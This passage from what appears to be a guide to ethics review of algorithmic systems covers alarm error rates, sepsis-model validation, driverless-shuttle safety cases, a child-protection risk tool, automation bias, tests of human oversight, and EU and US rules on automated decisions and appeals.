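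Patients with unusual symptoms are hard for both software and staff to spot, so reviewers who multiply the two error rates will underestimate how many ill patients both miss. Suppose the software misses 20% of ill patients, or 40 out of 200, and nurses also miss 20%. If their errors were unrelated, the nurses would miss eight of those 40 patients. If nurses instead miss half of the patients that the software misses, both miss 20. The number rises further if nurses check less often because they trust the system.

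### Missed patients and ignored alarms

Suppose a hospital uses a warning system on 10,000 patients, of whom 2% become seriously ill. The system flags 80% of the patients who become ill (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

- Of the 200 ill patients, it catches 160 and misses 40.
- Of the 9,800 others, it wrongly flags 980.
- Of its 1,140 alarms, 160 are right, which is about 14%.

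Most alarms are false, even though the system is right about most patients, because well patients outnumber ill ones 49 to 1. On a ward where 10% of patients become ill, about 47% of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

The hospital can change the threshold, but every setting has drawbacks. The middle row below shows the system just described, and the other two show plausible results for a lower and a higher threshold.

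| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 180 | 20 | 1,960 | 8% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| High | 60% | 96% | 120 | 80 | 392 | 23% |

Moving from the middle to the low threshold catches 20 more patients and adds 980 false alarms, or 49 for each extra patient. That seems worthwhile if a false alarm takes two minutes of a nurse's time and a missed case can be fatal.

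The calculation changes if staff start to ignore alarms. Suppose they respond promptly to 60% of alarms at the low threshold, 80% at the middle one and 95% at the high one. Then 108, 128 and 114 ill patients get prompt help, respectively. The fewest patients get prompt help at the low threshold, even though it detects the most. The hospital can't know these response rates in advance, so it should measure them in a limited trial before choosing a threshold for every ward.

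### Epic's sepsis model since 2021

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), an outside study of Epic's first sepsis model, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, research on admitted patients found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, in 1,000 stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would catch about 23 cases, miss 47 and raise 170 false alarms.

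Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of its warnings may have come too late to give them new information.

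In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found that it beat the first version on every measure at every site. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases.

| Site | AUC | Threshold needed | Alarms that were right | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
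| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

The last column matters because the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, this left 70% of cases, so the 60% figure represents only about 42% of all cases.

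The share of alarms that are correct also depends on whether a hospital counts them by patient or by prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, found that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only about 4% of individual alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who answers each alert experiences the second rate, so reviewers should ask for both.

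In the four-site study, the alarms could have made the model look more accurate, because an alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the study used to define sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect from the alarms less likely. The study also wasn't designed to measure whether the model saves lives.

In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A reviewer at an organisation still using the old version should ask why it hasn't switched.

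### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the reasons for believing it, and the test results or other evidence that support those reasons.

Safety cases are now central to the international rules for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists what manufacturers need: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after launch. The rules don't set a single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

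Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. Its main claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk on this route, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h. Part of the safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops for people in its path | It detects them farther away than its stopping distance | Track tests with dummies of different sizes, clothing and skin tones |
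| It stays within its operating limits | It detects rain, darkness and route changes, and slows or stops | Road tests in changing weather |
| It fails safely | If a sensor fails, it uses a backup to reach a safe stopping place | Tests that disable each sensor in turn |
| Updates keep it safe | Nobody installs a version that has not passed the same tests | Version records and test results |

The operating limits should come from the evidence. Stopping distance is

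*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

where *v* is speed, *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the braking rate. At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), with a half-second delay and braking of 4 m/s², the shuttle needs about 13 metres. If it reliably detects a child 20 metres away, it can stop in time. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, it needs 21.5 metres and could hit the child. At 20 km/h in the wet, it needs about 10.5 metres. The approval should therefore set a limit of 20 km/h in rain.

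The shuttle's fallback needs as much care as its normal driving. Stopping at once isn't always safe, because the shuttle could block an ambulance or stop on a level crossing. The company should mark safe stopping places along the route and show that the shuttle can reach one after each plausible failure.

Road tests alone can't support the main claim, that serious injuries happen less than once per million kilometres. To show this with 95% confidence, the shuttle would have to drive about three million kilometres without a serious injury, which would take 82 years at 100 km a day. This is the best reason to combine simulations, track tests and road tests in one argument, though the company must also show that its simulations match real roads.

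In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the new rules but called them a beginning and not "definitive validation" of the technology.

### Controlling updates

A safety case covers the version the company tested. Suppose an updated hospital warning system catches 170 of 200 ill patients, while the old version caught 160. The update may catch 25 patients the old version missed but miss 15 that the old version caught. The overall detection rate has improved, but if all 15 are cancer patients, the hospital has a new hazard on its cancer ward.

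Before installing an update, the team should list the claims that depend on the changed part, repeat the tests behind them, and compare the old and new versions case by case. It should then install the update in one ward or a few vehicles, with a way to return to the old version. The hospital should reset the alarm threshold each time someone retrains the model, since a score of 30 may no longer mean the same thing.

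Under US law, a medical-device manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a plan for changes it expects to make. The plan sets out what the manufacturer may change and how it will test each change. Changes outside the plan may need a new application. An ethics review can use the same arrangement. Retraining the system on data from more recent patients might need only a repeat of the agreed tests, while using it on children would need a new review.

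### The Nimrod inquiry's objection

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in an area that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression. The aircraft had a safety case that described it as safe.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into an aircraft fire, found that people had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that writing its safety case had become paperwork. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) adds that the manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, with 40% of the risks still open or not properly dealt with, including the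 one that caused the fire.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. The documents were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to show that equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Auditors checked the process and not the substance. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints, so the problem was not limited to one aircraft or to the armed forces.

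Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, give operators and maintainers a major role, keep the documents short, and call them "risk cases". John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, advised arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". Kelly also warned that organisations often have someone to write the argument but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

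A new name alone won't do much, but a challenger who asked what would happen if fuel reached the pipe might have caught the Nimrod fault. The ministry accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority, according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009).

A co-chair of the UN group that drafted the new rules for driverless vehicles said they rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits systems too varied for one test, but it also makes it more likely that persuasive paperwork could get an unsafe vehicle approved. Reviewers should add a few tests that every vehicle must pass however strong its safety case, such as stopping for a child when travelling at the approved speed.

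### Missed children and wrongly investigated families

In child protection, missing a child in danger and investigating a family needlessly are both safety hazards. An investigation can frighten children and parents, and in severe cases it ends with a court removing a child from home.

The Allegheny tool scores each referral from 1 to 20. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that it guides decisions only on less serious referrals, mostly about neglect, because state law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to. Allegheny County says the tool supports professional judgment and does not replace it. A supervisor can still overrule the default, but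 it constrains staff more than advice would.

The high-risk label can also cover children whose own scores are low. The ACLU's audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, describes a family whose three children score 5, 10 and 18. The tool uses the highest score, so the whole household counts as high risk even if the call was about the child who scored 5. Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of cases in the data used to set the scale. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of at least one such score. The real figure is lower because siblings share much of their family history, but larger families are still more likely to get the label.

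WESA (2023) reports that Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer, filed a complaint about the tool with the Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Frank filed or helped with similar claims for other families, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. These complaints don't prove that the score caused an investigation or a removal, but reviewers should check how records of disability affect the score.

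The best evidence of benefit comes from other counties. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool with 4,681 referrals. When staff could see the score, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, and the overall rate of investigations did not rise. Staff did not simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that having the score left them more time to think about what had changed in the family. In simulations, staff with the tool did better than the tool alone.

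*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a test of another tool on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Later reports of maltreatment fell, but foster-care placements rose among the children at highest predicted risk. Reviewers would need to know whether those placements were necessary before calling the result a success.

A risk score can also have little effect on decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and rarely changed a decision to match the tool. An agency therefore can't assume another county's results will apply to its own staff.

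### The disputed evidence on racial gaps

Critics and defenders of the Allegheny tool often compare it with different baselines. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculates what would happen if the tool made the decisions alone.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
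|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The tool alone would have widened the gap, but staff using it left the gap almost unchanged. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone. Their objection is fair, but the calculation still shows what could happen if staff came to accept every recommendation. It does not show whether the tool or the staff are more accurate. The researchers first found the tool more accurate by 4.5 points, but less accurate by two points after the county sent corrected data.

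Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 and found a larger improvement. The gap in investigations, which had been 10.9 points, fell by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced, dropping sharply at first and then partly widening again. In the highest-risk group, where the default applies, it fell by 6 points. The gap in removals from home fell by about half, although this result is statistically weaker when the analysis includes a control group. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful, though their involvement is no reason to dismiss the findings.

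Their figures on errors are mixed. The share of referrals that staff did not investigate but that led to a removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children, but the gap between the groups stayed at about 1.5 percentage points. Investigations that found nothing to substantiate also fell for both groups, by 18%.

A smaller racial gap isn't always an improvement. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that the gap in cases opened had narrowed because the county opened more cases on white children. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group, accepted this finding but objected to how the gap had narrowed. The change protected those white children if they were in danger, but if they weren't, the county made the outcome more equal by intruding on more families.

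Allegheny County's second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), also found smaller racial differences, but attributed them to the tool together with related changes in policy and practice. The ACLU audit found that the household rule labels 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

On this evidence, the tool has probably not widened racial gaps as staff have used it, and it may have narrowed them. The evidence doesn't support letting it decide alone. All these studies use investigations and removals as outcomes, which depend on what officials did. The hospital records in Grimon and Mills' trial are a better measure of harm, but only 4% of the children were Black. A reviewer could reasonably approve the tool on three conditions: staff see each child's own score, the county tracks injuries as well as removals, and someone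 outside the development team examines a sample of families the default sent to investigation.

### Questions for the checklist

1. How could the system injure someone, including by giving no warning or bringing unneeded intervention?
2. For each hazard that could kill, what control exists besides a warning or training, and does it create a new hazard?
3. How many cases would the system catch, miss and flag wrongly here, counting people who have no usable score?
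4. How many alarms can staff answer in a shift, and how many do they ignore in a trial?
5. Where, when and for whom may the system operate, and how does it detect that it is outside those limits?
6. What happens when the system fails, and has anyone tested that in real working conditions?
7. Who tried to disprove the safety case, and did the people who operate the system help to write it?
8. Which changes need new tests, which need a new review, and who can restore the old version?
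9. For a protective system, what evidence besides the agency's own decisions shows that it prevents harm?

The organisation should not launch the system if any of these is true:

- A hazard that could kill has no tested control.
- Nobody has tested the current version on local people and conditions.
- The expected alarms exceed what staff can answer.
- The system has no safe fallback, or cannot detect that it needs one.
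- Nobody on duty has the authority and the means to switch it off.

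## Human review, explanations and appeals

In most of the systems described so far, a recruiter, loan officer or nurse makes the final decision, and organisations often cite that person as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. The people affected have another safeguard if they can find out what happened and ask someone to reconsider. An ethics review should test whether both safeguards work, because either can be formally in place without correcting any mistakes.

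### What an overseer needs

Suppose a loan officer sees a risk score of 71 beside an application. To catch a mistake, the officer has to know whether 71 means a 71% chance of default or a rank, and where the model tends to go wrong. The officer also needs enough time to review the application, information besides the score, and the authority to approve the loan despite the score. If any of these is missing, an overseer (someone who checks a system's individual outputs) can do little but agree with the system.

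Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes California's three-part test of human involvement. The reviewer must understand the system's output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The test does not cover how much time the reviewer spends. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each of 400 CVs would need more than 33 hours, so an employer that claims human involvement should show that its reviewers have enough time.

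The National Law Review notes that California's rules don't cover a system with enough human involvement. An employer that exaggerates its recruiters' role therefore avoids the paperwork, and its applicants lose the notices and appeals that the rules would have given them.

A separate California law, SB 947, covers dismissal and discipline from 1 July 2027. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the output, and the employer can't use any output that person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee gets a written notice naming a person to contact, and can ask for a description of the data used. The penalty is $500 per violation. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, workers can't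 sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the labor commissioner and public prosecutors.

The corroboration rule has a serious gap. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that the human may use the same data that produced the output. If a broken scanner makes a warehouse packer look slow, a manager who checks the scanner's log will wrongly confirm that the packer is slow. An earlier version of the rule required an independent investigation, according to a California Legislature analysis.

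SB 947 also gives workers no right to appeal. An early draft of its predecessor, SB 7, gave workers 30 days to appeal and employers 14 business days to respond, according to LegiPlex. Legislators removed the right to appeal before passing SB 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. The governor vetoed the bill anyway. An organisation can still adopt the draft's deadlines voluntarily.

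### Experiments on whether people correct machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, measured it in hiring. The 528 participants reviewed CVs for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. In each round, they saw five candidates and chose three to interview. Two of the five were white men, two were equally qualified men from one other racial group, and one was unqualified.

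Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI with no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time when the AI's bias was severe. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

The participants were online volunteers with no job to fill, so the 90% figure may not apply to professional recruiters. The main candidates were also equally qualified, so participants could follow biased advice without choosing a weaker candidate, and the bias was hard to detect from any single choice. But real shortlists often contain people of similar merit, and a recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time is no better able to notice a pattern of bias.

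In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. An organisation therefore can't rely on its staff to correct for a known bias in a model.

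Experience reduces automation bias somewhat. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and less than half the time when it was wrong.

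Training, the usual remedy, may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Half got advice from a language model, with errors deliberately added in three of six cases. They scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who got unaltered advice. The trial was small, and its language model, GPT-4o, is now old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but overseers might be less prepared for the ones that remain.

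In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs each. Some recruiters used a more accurate AI and others a less accurate one. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort, and their own assessments were less accurate. If that holds elsewhere, upgrading the software can weaken the human check on it, so reviewers should repeat their oversight tests after each upgrade.

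However, people can correct machines. Allegheny County's child-protection staff, who had the caller's account as well as the risk score, were less likely to follow scores that a software fault had made wrong. Across the 106 experiments combined in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but they tended to gain from the combination when they were better than the AI on their own. An overseer is therefore most useful when they have information the model lacks.

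In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they generally require a kind of oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide reliably. He argues that such policies also cause harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and shifting blame from the officials who adopted it to the staff who oversee it. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the use, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

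Ethics reviewers can apply the same burden of proof without waiting for a new law, as long as they also test the human process that the algorithm would replace.

### Arrangements that help

When people see AI advice affects how much they rely on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make 199 participants think before accepting AI advice about the nutrients in meals. Participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an organisation that chooses its interface by staff satisfaction may choose a less effective one.

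Explanations alone can make human review worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) found that showing people an explanation made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

In the Washington experiment, participants who took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening CVs were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The test is inexpensive, but a single experiment can't show that the effect lasts.

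The recruiter with 400 CVs could combine these findings by judging a random sample and the candidates near the cut-off before seeing their scores, then comparing those judgments with the scores.

### Testing oversight at work

Reviewers usually begin with the override rate, the share of cases in which the overseer departs from the system's recommendation. Suppose it is 2%. The vendor may say that the system is nearly always right, while a critic may say that the staff are rubber-stamping. The rate can't tell them who is correct, because

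override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*

where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the overseer catches, and *w* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Two very different offices can both override 20 of 1,000 cases:

| | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs changed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, alert staff | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
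| Poor system, passive staff | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |

A high override rate is no easier to interpret, since staff may be catching errors or replacing good recommendations with their own prejudices.

Reviewers can separate *e* from *c* by adding invented cases with known mistakes to the overseer's queue and counting how many the overseer catches. For the CV screener, these might include a strong candidate whose dates the parser has misread, or two applicants with swapped scores. The queue should also contain invented cases with correct outputs, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch every mistake. The planted mistakes should be rare, or staff will become more suspicious than usual. Nobody should use a real applicant's altered record to make a decision.

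If the overseer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. Suppose the same overseer made 18 correct overrides in 1,000 real cases. The system probably made about 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 errors, and the overseer missed about 12 of them. This estimate assumes the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so staff who know the work should help design them.

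Time records are a useful cross-check. A recruiter who approves 400 rankings in two hours spends an average of 18 seconds on each, so reviewers should ask which CVs the recruiter opened. A quick decision can be right when a case is easy. It is more worrying if difficult cases take no longer than easy ones, or if decision times drop sharply towards the end of a shift.

The last test compares the outcomes of overrides with the model's predictions. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model refused, and the model had predicted that 15% of them, or 30 people, would default. If only 12 do, the officers are probably using information that the model lacks, and the team should find out what it is. This test works only for approvals, because nobody learns whether applicants whom officers refused against the model's recommendation would have repaid. Reviewers should also compare overrides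 by group. If officers approve 6% of the applicants the model refused from one group and 2% from another, their overrides are widening the gap in approval rates.

Reviewers should also ask what happens to staff who disagree with the system. An overseer has no real authority if they must write a page to justify overriding a recommendation but can accept one without writing anything.

### Article 22 and the Uber fine

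European law has restricted fully automated decisions for decades. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to the summary in Rijo (2026), *Explaining automated decision-making*, regulators' guidelines require human involvement to be more than "a token review", so having a clerk approve every score doesn't exempt a decision from the article.

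Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Since February 2026, Britain has instead generally allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

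In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Case C-634/21 on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that supplies scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply to a credit bureau even when the bank sends the refusal letter. The same reasoning could well apply to a vendor whose CV scores determine which applications an employer reads.

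A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

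In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and had deactivated others temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, France's data protection authority. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were blocked.

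The case against Uber began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has made a final decision. Even if the fine stands, a driver whose account was blocked in 2018 will have waited eight years for the ruling, so an organisation's own appeals process matters more to the person affected.

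Uber's case was easy in one respect, because the regulator found no human involvement. Recruitment will raise the harder question of how much a human has to do. On 11 November the European Data Protection Board announced in *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy* that it had chosen the topic for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, which CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD* identifies as recruitment using AI. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* predicts that national authorities will check whether human review is real, whatever employers call it. An employer that has planted errors to test its reviewers and kept the results will be much better able to show this than one with only a policy document.

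### Notice, explanation, correction and appeal

Notice, explanation, correction and appeal each give a person something different, though organisations often treat them as one duty. Notice means telling a person that a system is involved. An explanation gives the reasons for a result, correction fixes a wrong fact, and an appeal gets someone with authority to decide again. An explanation lets a person appeal without having to guess what went wrong, but they can do nothing about a mistake it reveals if they cannot appeal.

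Since 5 October 2026, employers in Spain have had to tell workers in writing about automated systems and explain the criteria used by those that affect matters such as pay, hours or dismissal. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that existing staff can ask for this information and must get it within 30 working days.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado and California will require the following for systems covered by their rules. The table draws on Colorado's statute and Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of the two states.

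| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | A prominent public notice is enough | A notice by the time the business collects the data, covering how the system works and the person's rights |
| Explanation | Within 30 days of a bad outcome, a plain description of the decision and the system's role | On request, how the system processed the person's data, what it produced and how the business used that |
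| Correction | Factual errors in personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions | Nothing specific in these rules, though state privacy law has a general right |
| Opt-out | None | Required, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies |
| Appeal | Human review, where "commercially reasonable" | A reviewer who can overturn the decision, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out |

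California's rules look stronger, but they have a large exception for hiring. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses a tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Rejected applicants will rarely be able to tell whether a tool meets those conditions.

In Colorado, the person who reconsiders a decision must have training and authority to override it, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and may not default to the system's output. That is a better definition of review than California's. But Colorado limits the right to what is "commercially reasonable" and sets no deadline for completing the review. It also lets a business withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer, whereas in the EU a regulator or court examines the trade-secret claim. According to the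 Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summary, the state's attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January. Those rules may settle some of the doubts.

### One rejection and two appeals

Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a payroll job in February 2027. The screening software misreads her two-column CV and records her ten years of payroll work as a gap. It scores her 31 out of 100. The recruiter opens only CVs that score above 60, so nobody reads hers.

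One employer rejects her the next day. It explains that software ranked her application, that the main reason for the rejection was a lack of payroll experience, and that interviews start in ten days. A link shows the facts that the software extracted, including "payroll experience: 0 years", which she corrects that evening. A manager who took no part in the first decision reads her original CV without seeing the score, compares it with the shortlisted ones, and adds her to the interviews four days later. The employer then searches for other two-column CVs, finds 11 more with the same fault, and reassesses those applicants without waiting for them to ask.

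At another employer, the notice arrives on day 29, after someone else has started the job. It says that an automated tool "assisted" the decision and links to a general privacy page. The applicant asks for a correction, and the employer replies that the law doesn't require it to correct scores. When she then asks for a human review, a staff member opens the same screen, sees a score of 31 and no payroll experience, and confirms the rejection "after careful consideration".

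Part of the second process probably breaks Colorado's law. The misread work history is a factual error, even though the score isn't correctable, and the staff member ignored the CV, which was the primary evidence. But a notice on day 29 is in time, and nothing in the law's section on consumer rights requires the employer to keep the job open. An ethics review should therefore set its own deadline, early enough for a successful appeal to change the result, which for a vacancy means before the interviews. When a decision cuts off someone's income, the organisation should normally delay it until the appeal ends.

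Reviewers can test this by submitting invented applications with a known error and then appealing. They should also check decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants, 50 appeal, and 20 win. The 40% success rate can't be applied to everyone else, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A manager then rereads a random 200 of the other 9,950 applications and reverses ten rejections. At that rate, the employer would reverse about 500 of the 9,950 if it reread them all, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 800. A small number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are sound.

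### Questions for the checklist

1. What does the overseer know that the system doesn't, and does the workload leave time to use it?
2. Can the overseer change a result without extra work or a penalty?
3. What share of seeded errors did overseers catch, and how many correct outputs did they change?
4. Were the overrides right, and did they help some groups more than others?
5. Has anyone repeated these tests since the last software update?
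6. Does the person learn that a system was involved, what it concluded and which facts it used?
7. How does the person correct a wrong fact, and does the organisation then run the decision again?
8. Who hears an appeal, do they see the original evidence, and can they overturn the decision while that still matters?
9. When an appeal reveals a fault, who looks for other people with the same problem?
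10. How many rejections would the organisation reverse in a random sample of people who never appealed?

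## Writing the review down

The Dutch regulator fined Uber eight years after the earliest events in the drivers' complaints. In that time, the people who approved a system may leave, and engineers will probably replace the model. An outsider, such as a regulator, a judge or the next head of lending, should be able to reconstruct from the review record alone what the reviewers knew, who decided, on what evidence and under what conditions.

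### One entry, written twice

An entry for one checklist question has nine parts. Suppose a bank's loan model may be too harsh on people with short credit histories. The team could record its answer in either of these ways:

| Part | Empty assurance | Entry that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model fair to people with short credit histories? | Does model 3.2 overstate the default risk of applicants with under two years of credit history? |
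| Answer | Yes. Rigorous testing confirmed strong performance in all segments. | Yes, by about 3 percentage points. |
| Evidence | Validation pack | 1,200 loans from 2024 to people with short histories, none used in training. Data and code are in file CR-114. |
| Threshold | In line with risk appetite | The model fails if predicted and actual default rates differ by more than 2 points. Set on 1 February 2027, eight days before the test. |
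| Result | Satisfactory | Predicted defaults: 132 (11%). Actual defaults: 96 (8%). Fail. |
| Owner | Credit risk team | Ruth Hale, head of personal loans |
| Disagreement | None | Tom Birch, who validated the model, wanted to wait for a retrained version. Hale replied that the present rules refuse even more of these applicants. |
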